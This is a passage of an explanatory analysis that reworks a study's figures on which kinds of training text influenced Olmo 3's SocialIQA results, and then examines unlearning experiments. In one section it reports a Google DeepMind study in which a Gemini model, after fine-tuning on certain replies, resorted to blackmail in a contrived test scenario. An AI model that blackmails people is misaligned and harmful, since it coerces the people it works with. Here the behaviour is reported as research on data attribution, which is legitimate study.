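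The layout of the pages could also produce the effect. In a bin of varied documents, opposing effects largely cancel, so extreme averages on three tests suggest that these pages are very similar. If many of them come from a few websites with the same template, the averages may partly measure the template. The paper does not investigate this, but HCAI-Lab has a tool for browsing the working set. An hour of reading would show what the pages discuss and how many sites they come from.

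The bin is also a tiny and unusual part of the training data, so findings about its text may not apply to the rest.

### The profiles without that bin

Testing whether a single bin drives SocialIQA's separateness requires removing that bin and recalculating the correlations. Matlin and colleagues instead compare whole profiles, which include the bin, so the comparison does not confirm their claim that no single bin is responsible. They do not report the correlations without the bin, but their published figures are enough to calculate them.

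The bin's squared z-score of 256 is 44% of SocialIQA's total of about 576. In the comparison with MMLU Social Sciences, the bin contributes 16.00 × (−7.31) = −117 to the sum of products, which lowers the correlation by 117/576, or 0.20.

The published correlation of 0.06 corresponds to a sum of products of 0.06 × 576 = 35. Removing the bin raises that sum to 35 + 117 = 152 and lowers the sums of squares to 576 − 256 = 320 for SocialIQA and 576 − 53 = 523 for MMLU Social Sciences. The new correlation is 152 / √(320 × 523) = 152 / 409 = 0.37. The same steps give the other two results.

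| SocialIQA compared with | Published correlation | Contribution of the bin | Correlation without the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −0.20 | 0.37 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −0.16 | 0.35 |

With the bin removed, SocialIQA still differs most from the other tests, but by much less than before. Its correlations with them are now 0.35 to 0.37, a moderate resemblance where before there was almost none, which fits with the documentation it shares with them. These correlations are still far below 0.76, and also below the 0.53 in the captions. Removing the bin changes the correlations among the other three tests by a few hundredths at most.

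Without the bin, SocialIQA is about equally similar to all three of the other tests. With the bin included, it appeared closest to ARC-Challenge, with a correlation of 0.22 against 0.06 and 0.09 for the other two, as one would expect if the two reasoning tests drew on some common source.

The bin also explains much of the uncertainty in the outlier statistic. When a program repeatedly draws samples of 576 bins at random, with repeats allowed, this bin is missing from about 37% of the samples and appears at least twice in 26%, and the statistic rises or falls accordingly. Without the bin, the statistic would be about 0.28 using the correlations in the captions, or about 0.45 using those in the main text, both still clearly positive.

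The findings about formats change more. Customer Support's 24 bins average +1.07 on SocialIQA, but the one bin contributes 16 of their total of about 25.7. The other 23 average +0.42, just behind Documentation at +0.44, so without that bin Customer Support does not stand out. It is still a supportive format, and three of its other bins, on adult content, health, and crime and law, are in SocialIQA's top 20.

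Documentation's low score on SocialIQA is robust. The format scores 1.76 lower there than its average on the other tests, with an interval of 1.27 to 2.31, and it does not include the literature bin. Removing that bin and recalculating the z-scores would raise its SocialIQA score only from 0.44 to about 0.63, still far below its scores of about 2 on the other tests. Social Life's higher score does not involve the bin either.

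The evidence is weakest for literature. Its average is negative on ARC-Challenge and 0.91 higher on SocialIQA, so its SocialIQA average must be below 0.91. The one bin contributes 16/24 = 0.67 to that average, so the other 23 kinds of writing about literature average at most about 0.25 and possibly less than zero. Yet Matlin and colleagues conclude from the topic's average that social reasoning aligns more strongly with "complex literary and narrative content". Short exchanges between members of a book club are poor evidence for that, and the rest of the topic provides little.

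### Social subjects against STEM subjects

The team compared social and STEM reasoning by subtracting each topic's average on ARC-Challenge from its average on SocialIQA. For knowledge, it subtracted the topic's average on MMLU STEM from its average on MMLU Social Sciences. A positive gap means the topic's average is higher on the social test.

| Pair | Topics leaning most towards the social test | Topics leaning most towards the STEM test |
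|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Literature +0.91, Education & Jobs +0.48, Sports & Fitness +0.41 | Travel −0.67, Science & Technology −0.66, Software Development −0.56 |
| Knowledge | Crime & Law +0.46, Politics +0.38, Fashion & Beauty +0.34 | Software Development −0.63, Hardware −0.38, Science & Technology −0.31 |

The knowledge row is mostly as expected, with law and politics on the social side and computing on the STEM side. The reasoning row is stranger, since Social Life is not among its three most social topics, and it is unclear why travel writing should help more with school science than with questions about people. Software Development and Science & Technology lean towards STEM in both rows, which is the best evidence that the method responds sensibly to subject matter.

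The largest gap between the social and STEM tests is 0.91 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge, so Matlin and colleagues conclude that the tests differ more sharply in reasoning, a claim that also appears in the paper's abstract. But the 0.91 is the gap for Literature, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the book-club bin. That bin differs by 16.00 + 1.92 = 17.92 between the two reasoning tests, which contributes 0.75 when averaged over 24 formats. The other 23 literature bins have an average gap of about 0.17.

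The largest remaining gap for reasoning is then Travel's 0.67, hardly more than the 0.63 for knowledge. A modest difference remains among the three topics that lean most towards STEM, whose gaps average 0.63 in the reasoning pair and 0.44 in the knowledge pair. These figures are provisional, because recalculating SocialIQA's z-scores without the bin would make the remaining scores about a third larger and could widen or narrow any of its gaps. HCAI-Lab has published the full table of scores, which would resolve this uncertainty.

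Whole profiles support the claim better than single topics do. The two reasoning tests, SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge, correlate at 0.37 even without the bin, so they are less alike than the two MMLU tests, which correlate at 0.53 or more on any reading of the paper.

The two MMLU tests are parts of one benchmark, whereas SocialIQA and ARC-Challenge differ in style and setting as well as in subject. The two reasoning tests would therefore probably have less similar profiles whatever abilities they required, so the comparison does not show that reasoning abilities are more specialised than knowledge. Without the bin, SocialIQA is also no further from ARC-Challenge than from MMLU Social Sciences, so the difference between the two reasoning tests mostly reflects SocialIQA's distance from all the other tests.

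### Questions answered rightly and wrongly

The team also split each test's questions into those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. It calculated a profile for each group and subtracted the profile for the incorrectly answered questions from the other. Both profiles measure influence towards the correct answer, even on questions where the model chose another one. A positive difference means that a bin ranks higher on the questions the model got right than on those it got wrong.

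The book-club bin has the largest positive difference on both reasoning tests (+13.1 on SocialIQA and +6.0 on ARC-Challenge) and the largest negative difference on both MMLU tests (about −2.2). Matlin and colleagues interpret this as a distinction between reasoning and factual recall.

The scores behind the differences give less reason to group the two reasoning tests together. On SocialIQA, the book-club bin scores +17.6 for questions the model answers correctly and +4.5 for the others, so it is supportive in both groups. On ARC-Challenge, it scores −0.8 and −6.8. The difference is +6.0, but both scores are negative, so the text is suppressive for science questions the model gets right and much more so for those it gets wrong. The paper explains this, but the project page calls the bin a top-positive region for ARC-Challenge, which a reader could easily take to mean that the text helps with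 science.

Ai2's article goes further: it reports that dialogue-rich, interpersonal writing was more influential on both reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests, and suggests that such writing may contribute to reasoning in general. The book-club bin does score higher on ARC-Challenge (−1.92) than on the MMLU tests (−7.31 and −5.75), but all three scores are negative. Comment sections, which are also conversational, are the lowest-scoring format on ARC-Challenge. The 20 highest bins on that test consist of documentation, academic writing, legal notices, tables, listings and a tutorial category, with no forum, FAQ or support pages. These results do not show that conversational text helps a model with science.

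The ARC-Challenge difference may also be unreliable. The base model answers about 83% of the questions correctly. If the instruct model does similarly well, it gets only about 200 questions wrong, and a few unusual ones could shift that group's profile considerably. SocialIQA's groups are much larger, so its difference of +13.1 is less likely to be due to chance.

Even there, the split does not establish that the book-club text caused the right answers. The questions that a model gets right differ from the others in many ways, such as length, wording and subject. Health documentation, the third most supportive bin for SocialIQA overall, has the test's largest negative difference, −4.6, so it ranks higher on the questions that the model got wrong. Perhaps Olmo 3 does better on SocialIQA questions that resemble ordinary conversation than on those with less natural phrasing. That would produce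 the same pattern even if neither kind of document had determined any of the answers.

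## The language of the most influential text

Labels such as Customer Support and Documentation give only a rough idea of what a bin contains, so Matlin and colleagues counted several kinds of words in the whole working set, then looked at the 20 bins that ranked highest for each test. Half of the top 20 bins for SocialIQA are conversational or personal, and the other half read more like technical manuals.

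### How the team counted

The team counted words after ranking the bins, so the counts had no effect on which documents it sampled, how it calculated influence or which bins ranked highest. If the influential text contains many words about feelings, that is not because the team selected it for those words.

The main counts are rates per 1,000 words for first-, second- and third-person pronouns and for mental-state words, which describe what goes on in people's minds, such as *think* or *want*. Three further scores measure signs of dialogue, social language and emotional language. The team expressed these as z-scores across all 576 bins.

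For a broader picture, the team wanted categories like those of LIWC, a program psychologists use to analyse word choice. LIWC's dictionaries are proprietary, so the team built an open substitute. The team merged word lists from Empath, a free text-analysis tool, into families such as emotion, social life and perception, and added its own lists and simple rules. It left out categories it could not reproduce properly, including moral language and risk.

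Counts like these are crude. "I think the printer is jammed" and "she thinks he is angry" each contain one mental-state word, but only the second is about somebody else's mind. The dialogue score also gives odd results. Documentation about literature scores +1.13, slightly above question-and-answer threads about social life at +1.07, and data tables about fashion score +0.99.

The counts also cover whole documents, but the influence calculation apparently used only the first 1,024 tokens of each. In a typical piece of industrial documentation, about 88% of the words come after that point.

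### Two kinds of text

Ten of SocialIQA's top 20 bins have conversational or personal formats. Four are customer support, two are question-and-answer forums, one is FAQs, one is comment sections, one is pages about social life where people introduce themselves, and one is creative writing about home and hobbies. The other ten are five bins of documentation, three of data tables, one of legal notices and one of tutorials. Bins from this second group hold ranks two to eight.

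Three bins show how far apart the two groups are.

| | Literature, Customer Support | Social Life, Q&A Forum | Industrial, Documentation | Working set average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for SocialIQA | 1 | 9 | 2 | |
| Words per document | 245 | 1,148 | 5,738 | 1,246 |
| First-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 26.9 | 46.4 | 1.5 | 16.1 |
| Second-person pronouns per 1,000 words | 33.4 | 30.0 | 0.6 | 11.4 |
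| Mental-state words per 1,000 words | 6.2 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| Dialogue (z-score) | +2.38 | +1.07 | −0.66 | 0 |
| Social language (z-score) | +1.82 | +2.10 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Emotional language (z-score) | +0.13 | +2.44 | −0.89 | 0 |

The industrial documentation ranks seven places higher than the threads about social life, even though one would expect the threads to teach a model more about people. The threads contain 24 times as many mental-state words as the documentation and a lot of emotional language.

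The top bin is harder to interpret. Its text is very short and uses *you* and *your* about three times as often as average. But it has only slightly more mental-state words than the working set as a whole, and its emotional language is close to average. It has 9.2 third-person pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 34.0 in the threads about social life. That is surprisingly few if these pages are book-club exchanges about why a character did something, which would be full of *he* and *she*.

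Customer support pages about crime and law have almost the same rate, 9.4, and those about adult content use *you* slightly more often than the top bin. Judging by these counts, the bin could easily contain ordinary help pages from bookshops or e-book services. The counts give little support to the paper's description, though they do not rule out book clubs. The format label may be more accurate than it first appears.

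The two groups of ten are based on format labels, not word counts, so they don't separate the language cleanly. The three other customer support bins use mental-state words less than average, at rates between 3.5 and 4.3. The tutorials about politics count as documentation-like, but they have a rate of 5.8 and address the reader about twice as often as the average text.

### The contrast with the other tests

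The team pooled the top bins for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU tests, which gave 27 distinct bins. Compared with these, SocialIQA's bins have on average 2.82 more mental-state words per 1,000, and their documents are 1,558 words shorter. They also score higher on dialogue (by 0.61 standard deviations), social language (0.70) and emotional language (0.71). The 95% intervals exclude zero for all five measures.

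Those intervals are probably too narrow, because the team calculated them by resampling documents within bins. The team avoided this method when comparing whole influence profiles, reasoning that with about 10,000 documents per bin, almost any difference would appear significant. The same objection applies here, and resampling within a fixed list of bins does not measure the larger uncertainty about which bins make the top 20.

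The contrast also arises mainly because the text that ranks highest for the other tests contains very few mental-state words. The published rates average 1.7 mental-state words per 1,000 across those tests' 27 bins, compared with 5.1 for the working set as a whole. The average across SocialIQA's 20 bins is 4.5, so the text that ranks highest for SocialIQA is not especially rich in mental-state words.

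SocialIQA's list contains two kinds of bins, which explains the difference. The conversational and personal bins average 7.5 mental-state words per 1,000. The documentation-like bins average 1.5, and their documents are about 4,000 words long, so they are almost indistinguishable from the other tests' top bins. All eight bins that SocialIQA shares with ARC-Challenge's top 20 are documentation-like. No conversational or personal bin is in the top 20 for any of the other three tests.

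Ten of SocialIQA's 20 bins are conversational or personal, which is not many more than chance would produce. At least eight of the 24 formats are of this kind, so 20 bins picked at random would include six or seven. The other three tests have no such bins, which is much further from a random draw.

Ai2's article describes SocialIQA as unusually dependent on interpersonal writing, which is fair as a comparison between tests. But the article leaves out the documentation, so a reader could easily conclude that most of the text supporting SocialIQA is conversation. The paper and the project page by Matlin and colleagues report both groups.

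The contrast extends beyond social reasoning. The team repeated the word counts for three commonsense tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for earlier language models. Snarks asks which of two statements is sarcastic, Causal Judgment asks about causes and intentions in short stories, and Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. As a group, their top bins differ from those of ARC-Challenge and the MMLU tests in the same five ways as SocialIQA's, and by at least as much. The team could not distinguish them from SocialIQA's top bins on any of the five measures.

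The strength of the evidence for this varies across the three tests. Snarks has only two personal bins in its top 20 and no conversational ones, so most of the contrast must come from the other two tests. The team treats Causal Judgment only as a cautionary case because the model's 57% accuracy is so close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Learning about people or matching a style

Conversational text could help a model on SocialIQA in two ways. The model could learn how people react, for example from a forum thread where someone asks how to apologise to a sister and others explain why she is hurt. Alternatively, the text could help because it resembles SocialIQA's questions, which are short, informal and followed by brief answers. Training on such text might make brief everyday answers more probable in general, without improving the model's understanding of people.

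The second explanation is plausible because of how researchers test models on SocialIQA. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), an earlier study of social reasoning in language models, gave each model the situation and the question, and counted the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Influence scores also depend on probability. "Mop up" could become more probable because the model has learned what people do about spilled food, or because it has learned that plain questions get two-word replies. The latter would also make "run around in the mess" more probable, so the influence score would rise but the model's accuracy might not.

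Some of the rankings reflect conversational style more than social language. Question-and-answer threads about fashion rank 13th for SocialIQA and comment sections about art rank 17th, although both have average amounts of social language. For Sports Understanding, which requires little insight into feelings, the two highest bins are question-and-answer threads about travel and customer support pages about history. Conversational text apparently helps with some everyday questions that have nothing to do with relationships.

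However, the form of a question followed by a short answer cannot be the whole explanation. Matlin and colleagues traced all four main tests from bare questions, and all four have fairly short answers. If that form were enough, conversational text should also support ARC-Challenge and the MMLU tests, but the highest bin for SocialIQA is suppressive for all three. Style could still explain the result if the match is in informality, since exam questions are more formal than SocialIQA's.

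Comparing bins with the same format gives better evidence, since their styles should be similar. Threads about games and about entertainment are nearly as long as those about social life, and both score well above average for dialogue, but neither is in SocialIQA's top 20. Customer support pages about history are also outside the top 20, though they average only 288 words and score +0.99 for dialogue. The subject of the text must therefore matter to some extent. The pages on which people introduce themselves also support this, since they rank tenth but are not questions and answers.

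Mental-state vocabulary does not seem to explain why the topic matters. Transcripts about entertainment contain 13.7 mental-state words per 1,000, not far below the threads about social life, and those about sport contain 13.3. Yet no transcripts appear in SocialIQA's top 20. Many of these words may come from speakers saying "I think" and "you know", which would teach a model little about other people.

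The content explanation also fits poorly with the results for other social tests. If interpersonal text taught a general ability to reason about people, it should support those tests too, but the top bins for the six main ones the team tried are mostly documentation and contain less social language than average. On balance, the evidence suggests that both content and style contribute to SocialIQA's profile, but it does not show how much each contributes. The top bin has by far the largest score, but its content is the least certain.

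The team traced only the correct answers. It could test whether the influence scores reflect style by also tracing the wrong answers to the same questions and subtracting their scores. Style would largely cancel out, because many of SocialIQA's wrong answers came from question-switching and so are written much like the right ones. If the top bin made "run around in the mess" more probable by as much as "mop up", its score of +16 would reflect style. If most of the score remained after the subtraction, the pages would contain something that helps the model choose between the answers. HCAI-Lab has published the saved document gradients, so other researchers could run this test with fairly little compute by computing gradients only for the wrong answers.

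A second experiment would change the documents instead. Researchers could rewrite threads about social life as plain third-person prose, keeping the advice but removing the conversation, and rewrite manuals about printers or boilers as short, chatty questions and answers. They would then compute influence scores for the original and rewritten versions. The rewritten advice should keep its influence on SocialIQA if content matters most, while the chatty manuals should gain influence if style does. Scoring 2,000 documents of each of the four kinds would take less than 30 hours on one GPU at the study's rate of about 280 documents per GPU-hour.

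## How much this text counts in the whole corpus, and what that means for choosing data

The team sampled every bin equally, so its rankings measure how much a typical document of each kind helps with a test, not how much all the text of that kind contributed to the model. Chandreyi Chakraborty, one of the lead researchers, told Ai2 that the study set out to find where social reasoning comes from. The answer also depends on the quantity of each kind of text. A kind that is very helpful per document can still account for almost none of an ability if the model saw very little of it.

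### From one document to the whole bin

The simplest estimate of a bin's total contribution multiplies its average influence by its size:

total(*b*) = *N*(*b*) · *I*(*b*)

Here *I*(*b*) is the average influence of the documents in bin *b*, and *N*(*b*) is the number of documents in that bin in the corpus. *N*(*b*) can also count tokens instead of documents, which gives long texts more weight. Either way, size matters a lot because the bins are so unequal. According to Matlin and colleagues, the ten largest of the 576 bins hold 27.8% of the tokens in the labelled, de-duplicated corpus, compared with the 1.7% they would hold if all bins were equal. The 100 largest hold 71.9%.

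| Bin | Documents | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Rank for SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, Customer Support | 34,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005% | 1 |
| Science & Technology, Documentation | 2.47 million | 19.88 | 0.94% | 8 |
| Software, Tutorial | 10.40 million | 16.25 | 0.77% | below 20 |
| Literature, Creative Writing | 10.71 million | 46.64 | 2.20% | below 20 |
| Science & Technology, Academic Writing | 44.44 million | 304.60 | 14.39% | below 20 |

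The published figure of 0.01 billion tokens for the top bin is heavily rounded. The bin's 34,000 pages average 245 words, which gives about 8.3 million words, or roughly 12 million tokens. The labelled corpus has about 2,100 billion tokens, so the bin with by far the highest score for SocialIQA makes up five or six tokens in every million. In the working set, one document in 568 comes from this bin, compared with about one in 32,000 in the labelled corpus.

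Software tutorials have about 1,300 times as many tokens as the top bin, which has a z-score of 16. If z-scores roughly measure influence, the tutorials would need an average score of only about 0.01 to match the top bin's total. That difference is far too small for the method to measure reliably.

The documentation on science and technology gives a firmer comparison, because its rank sets a lower limit on its score. The customer support bins other than literature average +0.42 on SocialIQA, so the highest of them must score at least 0.42. That bin ranks 15th and the documentation ranks eighth, so the documentation must also score at least 0.42. Its total contribution is therefore at least 40 times that of the literature bin when weighted by tokens, and nearly twice as large when weighted by documents. This calculation treats a z-score of zero as zero influence, which is only approximately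 right.

### The team's own check

Matlin and colleagues also weighted the bins by token count, and describe the result in the paper's discussion of limitations. The sign of each bin's influence stays the same, but the order of the bins changes. With this weighting, SocialIQA's largest positive contributions come from high-volume technical and tutorial text. The team does not name these bins or give the size of their contributions in the June version.

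The token-weighted check is further evidence against the idea that Olmo 3 learned social reasoning mainly from stories. Creative writing on the topic of literature is the third-largest bin in the corpus, with nearly three times as many tokens as the largest tutorial bin. Even a modest positive average influence would have put it near the top of a token-weighted ranking, yet the team mentions only technical and tutorial text. This fiction therefore has either little influence per document on SocialIQA or a negative influence.

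Certain kinds of conversational text therefore have an unusually strong influence per document, but this does not hold for conversational text in general or across the corpus as a whole. The corpus includes informal writing such as personal blogs about entertainment (23.88 billion tokens) and comment sections about games (15.98 billion), but neither bin is in SocialIQA's top 20.

Small bins are also over-represented at the top of the list. Four of SocialIQA's top 20 bins are among the 20 smallest in the corpus by tokens, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Only one, science and technology documentation, is among the 20 largest. Each of the other three tests has three of the 20 smallest bins in its top 20. Rare combinations of topic and format may contain pages from only a few sources, so a high rank may partly reflect how uniform a bin is.

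### Problems with adding up influence

The token-weighted check doesn't show that Olmo 3 learned about people mostly from software tutorials. The total for a very large bin is a tiny average multiplied by millions of documents, so any systematic error in the average is multiplied too. If the method overrated every software tutorial by 0.01 on the z-score scale, that error alone would be about as large as the literature bin's entire contribution.

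How to weight the documents is also uncertain. TrackStar rescales every document's gradient to the same length, which removes how strongly each document affected the model. Weighting by document counts a 6,900-token research paper the same as a 360-token support page, while weighting by token counts it about 19 times as much, although the influence score apparently reflects only the paper's first 1,024 tokens. The true weight could lie between these values or outside them.

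Neither method accounts for repetition. The average document appeared about three times in training, but the number of copies varies because Ai2 repeated only text it judged to be high quality. If its measure of quality favours polished explanatory prose over forum chat, the de-duplicated figures understate the share of technical text in training. Researchers could correct for this by counting the copies in each bin and weighting by those counts.

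Matlin and colleagues still had a good reason to report influence per document. They wanted to know which abilities a given kind of text supports, and totals would largely reflect which kinds are common. Academic writing on science and technology holds a seventh of all the tokens, so it could dominate the totals for almost any test. The social and STEM tests might then look alike only because the same few bins dominated their totals.

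The comparison of influence profiles would therefore be worth repeating with each bin weighted by its token count. The literature bin would then have almost no effect on the correlations. If SocialIQA still differed clearly from the other tests, the difference would apply to most of the training data as well as to the rare kinds of text.

### Would changing the mixture change the ability?

Developers who choose training data need to know what would happen if they changed the amount of some kind of text. Ai2 cautions against treating the results as a simple recipe, such as adding literature to improve social reasoning. It says researchers can now test the effects of enriching, reweighting or removing influential data.

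Influence scores can be used to predict the effect of very small changes to the training data. A developer with a fixed training budget has to remove one document to add another. Replacing a document from bin *a* with one from bin *b* should change the model's support for the correct answers by *I*(*b*) − *I*(*a*), which is proportional to the difference between the two bins' z-scores. The table shows this z-score difference, in standard deviations for each test, when the document removed is an average news article.

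| Replacement | SocialIQA | MMLU Social Sciences | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average documentation | +1.06 | +3.42 | +2.60 | +3.04 |
| Customer support about literature | +16.62 | −6.29 | −1.29 | −5.00 |

Replacing news with customer support text about literature should help with SocialIQA and harm the other three tests. A developer who cared only about SocialIQA might accept that, but one building a general model probably would not. Replacing news with documentation should help with all four, but a model trained only on documentation would presumably be poor at most things, including questions about people. The scores describe the effect of adding the next document, and that effect will change as the mixture changes.

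Supply is another obstacle. Making customer support about literature 1% of a six-trillion-token mix would take 60 billion tokens, and only about 12 million are available. Ai2 would have to repeat each page nearly 5,000 times, and the model would probably memorise the pages instead of learning anything general from them. Ai2 could look for similar pages elsewhere or have a model write them, but it would first need to know which feature of the originals matters. If the originals help because their style resembles SocialIQA's questions, adding similar pages might raise the score without improving social reasoning.

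#### Retraining on different mixtures

The direct test is to train models from scratch on different mixtures and compare them. Wettig and colleagues developed the WebOrganizer categories with this use in mind. In *Organize the Web* (2025), they studied how to mix topics and formats to improve a model's performance on standard tests. Adjusting the mixture helped, and it brought a further gain when combined with existing methods that select text for quality. The categories evidently capture differences that matter in training, which supports the Georgia Tech team's decision to use them.

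However, such experiments measure something different from the influence scores. A new mixture changes the share of many bins at once, so researchers cannot credit a better result to any one of them. The best mixture also depends on which test scores they want to improve. A mixture chosen to raise scores on school and university exams might contain less of the text that helps with SocialIQA.

Ai2 had to make choices of this kind for Olmo 3. Willison (2025), a blog on software and AI, quotes Ai2's description of Dolma 3 as a corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens. The mix for the 7B model has about six trillion, including repeats, so Ai2 used some documents several times and left out much of the other text. The Georgia Tech study did not vary this mix, so it cannot show whether a different selection would have produced a model with better or worse social reasoning.

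Researchers could connect the two approaches with a more targeted experiment. They could train one group of small models on the ordinary mixture, a second with twice as many question-and-answer threads about social life, and a third with the same number of extra threads about games, to control for the format. If the influence scores are a useful guide to choosing data, the second group should assign higher probabilities to SocialIQA's correct answers than the third. Threads about social life suit this test better than the literature bin because their content is easier to interpret and their link to social reasoning is more plausible.

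### Why removing data can fail

Removing influential text may have less effect than its scores suggest, because the model can learn the same thing from what remains. Google DeepMind found a case of this in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage after pretraining in which a model learns to imitate example replies to prompts. Its earlier informal update, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, had traced most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models to pretraining combined with SFT. The researchers did not extend that conclusion to other companies' models.

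In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined why deleting bad examples often leaves the bad behaviour in place. Two of the behaviours were date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them, varying only the replies. The model showed both behaviours when trained on replies written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when trained on the replies from Olmo's data, which two other models had written.

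The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the two replies mentioned a date. The date confusion disappeared when they used Olmo's replies for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest, and it appeared when they did the reverse. These examples seemed to be the cause, but deleting them from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the confusion. The same happened with blackmail and 540 examples that involved role-play.

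Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour in the remaining examples makes up for the deleted ones. Olmo's replies gave the model a different way to respond to prompts about dates, while after deletion it had to generalise from Gemini's other replies. The researchers do not know whether the model picked up milder forms of the behaviour from those replies or inferred a whole character from them.

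They also point out that attributing a behaviour to training data by estimating the effect of small removals works when the behaviour depends on a few particular examples. But if any sufficiently large subset of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples changes nothing, so every example can appear unimportant.

Social reasoning could easily be an ability of this kind. People apologise, take offence and hide their motives in novels, memoirs, court reports and arguments about football. Each kind of text might have a low influence score because the model can learn much the same things from the others, even if removing all of them would harm the ability. A developer who deleted every page about social life would still leave billions of tokens of fiction and personal blogs in the training data.

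The fine-tuning result is only indirect evidence about pretraining, though. Gemini 3 Flash had already learned from its pretraining data what blackmail is and how people talk about dates, and the 10,000 fine-tuning examples affected whether it behaved in certain ways. Pretraining has to create abilities, so deleting text at that stage could have a larger effect, especially on knowledge that appears in few places, such as the repair instructions for a rare machine. The Gemini replies also came from a single model with consistent habits, so the remaining examples were more likely to carry traces of whatever the researchers had deleted than web pages written by millions of different people would be.

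The first of these differences may not matter much for an ability like social reasoning, which a model can learn from so much other text. The experiment does suggest that pretraining studies would be better if they replaced text as well as deleting it. Researchers could train one model without the threads about social life and another with those threads replaced by equally long ones about computer hardware. If both models did as well on SocialIQA as a model trained on the original data, the threads would be unnecessary, even if their influence scores were high.

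## Making the model forget the influential text

Influence scores are estimates, and the scores alone can't show whether they are right. Forum threads could score high for SocialIQA only because their gradients shared some feature of style with the questions. Testing the scores requires changing the model and measuring what happens.

Retraining Olmo 3 without the influential documents was far too expensive, so the Georgia Tech team used machine unlearning instead. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe this as selectively removing knowledge or data from a trained model without full retraining. Developers mostly want it for practical reasons, such as removing private or copyrighted material. Matlin and colleagues used it to check their scores. If the high-scoring documents matter more to SocialIQA, forgetting them should lower the model's accuracy more than forgetting other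 documents does.

### How the forgetting works

Training on a document uses its gradient to move the model's weights in the direction that improves the model's predictions of the document. Unlearning moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes those predictions worse. Unlearning alone soon ruins the model, because the weights that help it predict one page of English also help it predict nearly every other page. The program therefore trains the model simultaneously on a forget set, which it should predict badly, and a retain set, which it should still predict well.

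The team combined the two with NGDiff (normalised gradient difference), a method that Xiaomeng Jin and colleagues published in 2025. Each step moves the weights in this direction:

update = *g*(retain)/‖*g*(retain)‖ − *g*(forget)/‖*g*(forget)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a gradient, so the formula scales both gradients to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the retain gradient is (3, 4), with length 5, and the forget gradient is (0, 10), with length 10. Plain subtraction gives (3, −6). The dot product of that step with the retain gradient is 9 − 24 = −15, so the step would make the model worse on the text it is supposed to keep. After rescaling, the update is (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 1) = (0.6, −0.2). Its dot product is 1.8 − 0.8 = +1 with the retain gradient and −2 with the forget gradient, so the step makes the model better on the text it should keep and worse on the text it should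 forget.

This works in general. If *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, the update's dot product with the rescaled retain gradient is 1 − *c*, which is never negative, and with the rescaled forget gradient it is *c* − 1, which is never positive. A small enough step therefore never harms the retain set as a whole, but it can still harm a particular ability that the retained documents make little use of.

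For each topic, the retain set held 1,000 documents from each of the other 23 topics, and the program drew new documents every 200 steps. When the model was forgetting literature, for example, it was still trained on text about social life, health and religion, but not on any other literature.

The program left the base model's weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies some of the model's matrices. The adapter files take up about 34 megabytes, according to HCAI-Lab's public download page, *Unlearning Checkpoints*. At four bytes per number, that is about 8.5 million numbers, or 0.1% of the model's size. The adapter changes only the attention matrices, which control how the model relates each token to earlier ones, while the influence scores also covered the matrices that process each token separately.

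To decide when the model had forgotten enough, Matlin and colleagues cut each forget document into segments, shuffled them, and measured how badly the original model predicted the scrambled text. They stopped unlearning when the model predicted the intact documents as badly as the original had predicted the scrambled ones. They also stopped after 5,000 steps, or if accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell below 90% of its starting level.

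In the runs that used 2,000 documents, the forget sets included only documents of at least 512 tokens. If the same minimum applied in the main experiment, it excluded the typical customer support page about literature, which has about 360 tokens. The model may therefore have forgotten very little of the text with the highest influence on SocialIQA.

### Damage and extra damage

After each run, the team merged the adapter into the base model and tested the merged model on the four benchmarks. Damage is the accuracy before unlearning minus the accuracy after, in percentage points. It can be negative because a model sometimes scores slightly higher after unlearning.

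Any unlearning is likely to do some harm, so the damage from a single run reveals little about which documents matter. The team therefore ran the procedure in pairs. One model forgot the documents from a topic with the highest influence on a given test, and the other forgot random documents from the same topic. The paired difference is the extra damage from choosing documents by influence:

*d* = damage(influential) − damage(random)

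Suppose the base model scores 80.3% on SocialIQA, 76.5% after forgetting influential documents about health, and 78.1% after forgetting random ones. The damage is 3.8 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second, so the paired difference, *d*, is 1.6 points. Since *d* also equals the difference between the two final scores, 78.1 − 76.5, an error in the base model's score cannot affect it.

### Influential documents against random ones

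In the main experiment, each model forgot 200 documents. The team ran all 24 topics with three random seeds each, which gave 72 pairs for each benchmark. Changing the seed varies chance details of training, such as the order of the documents.

| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra damage (points) | 95% interval | *p*, 72 pairs | *p*, 24 topic averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | +1.60 | +1.30 to +2.20 | 0.00001 | 0.022 |
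| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | +0.20 | −0.03 to +0.55 | 0.028 | 0.227 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | +0.17 | −0.18 to +0.42 | 0.227 | 0.384 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

After forgetting the influential documents, the model answered about 16 fewer SocialIQA questions correctly per 1,000 than after forgetting random ones. The effect on MMLU STEM was about an eighth as large and may be zero. There was no reliable effect on MMLU Social Sciences. On ARC-Challenge, the model answered three more of the 1,172 questions correctly after forgetting the influential documents than after forgetting random ones.

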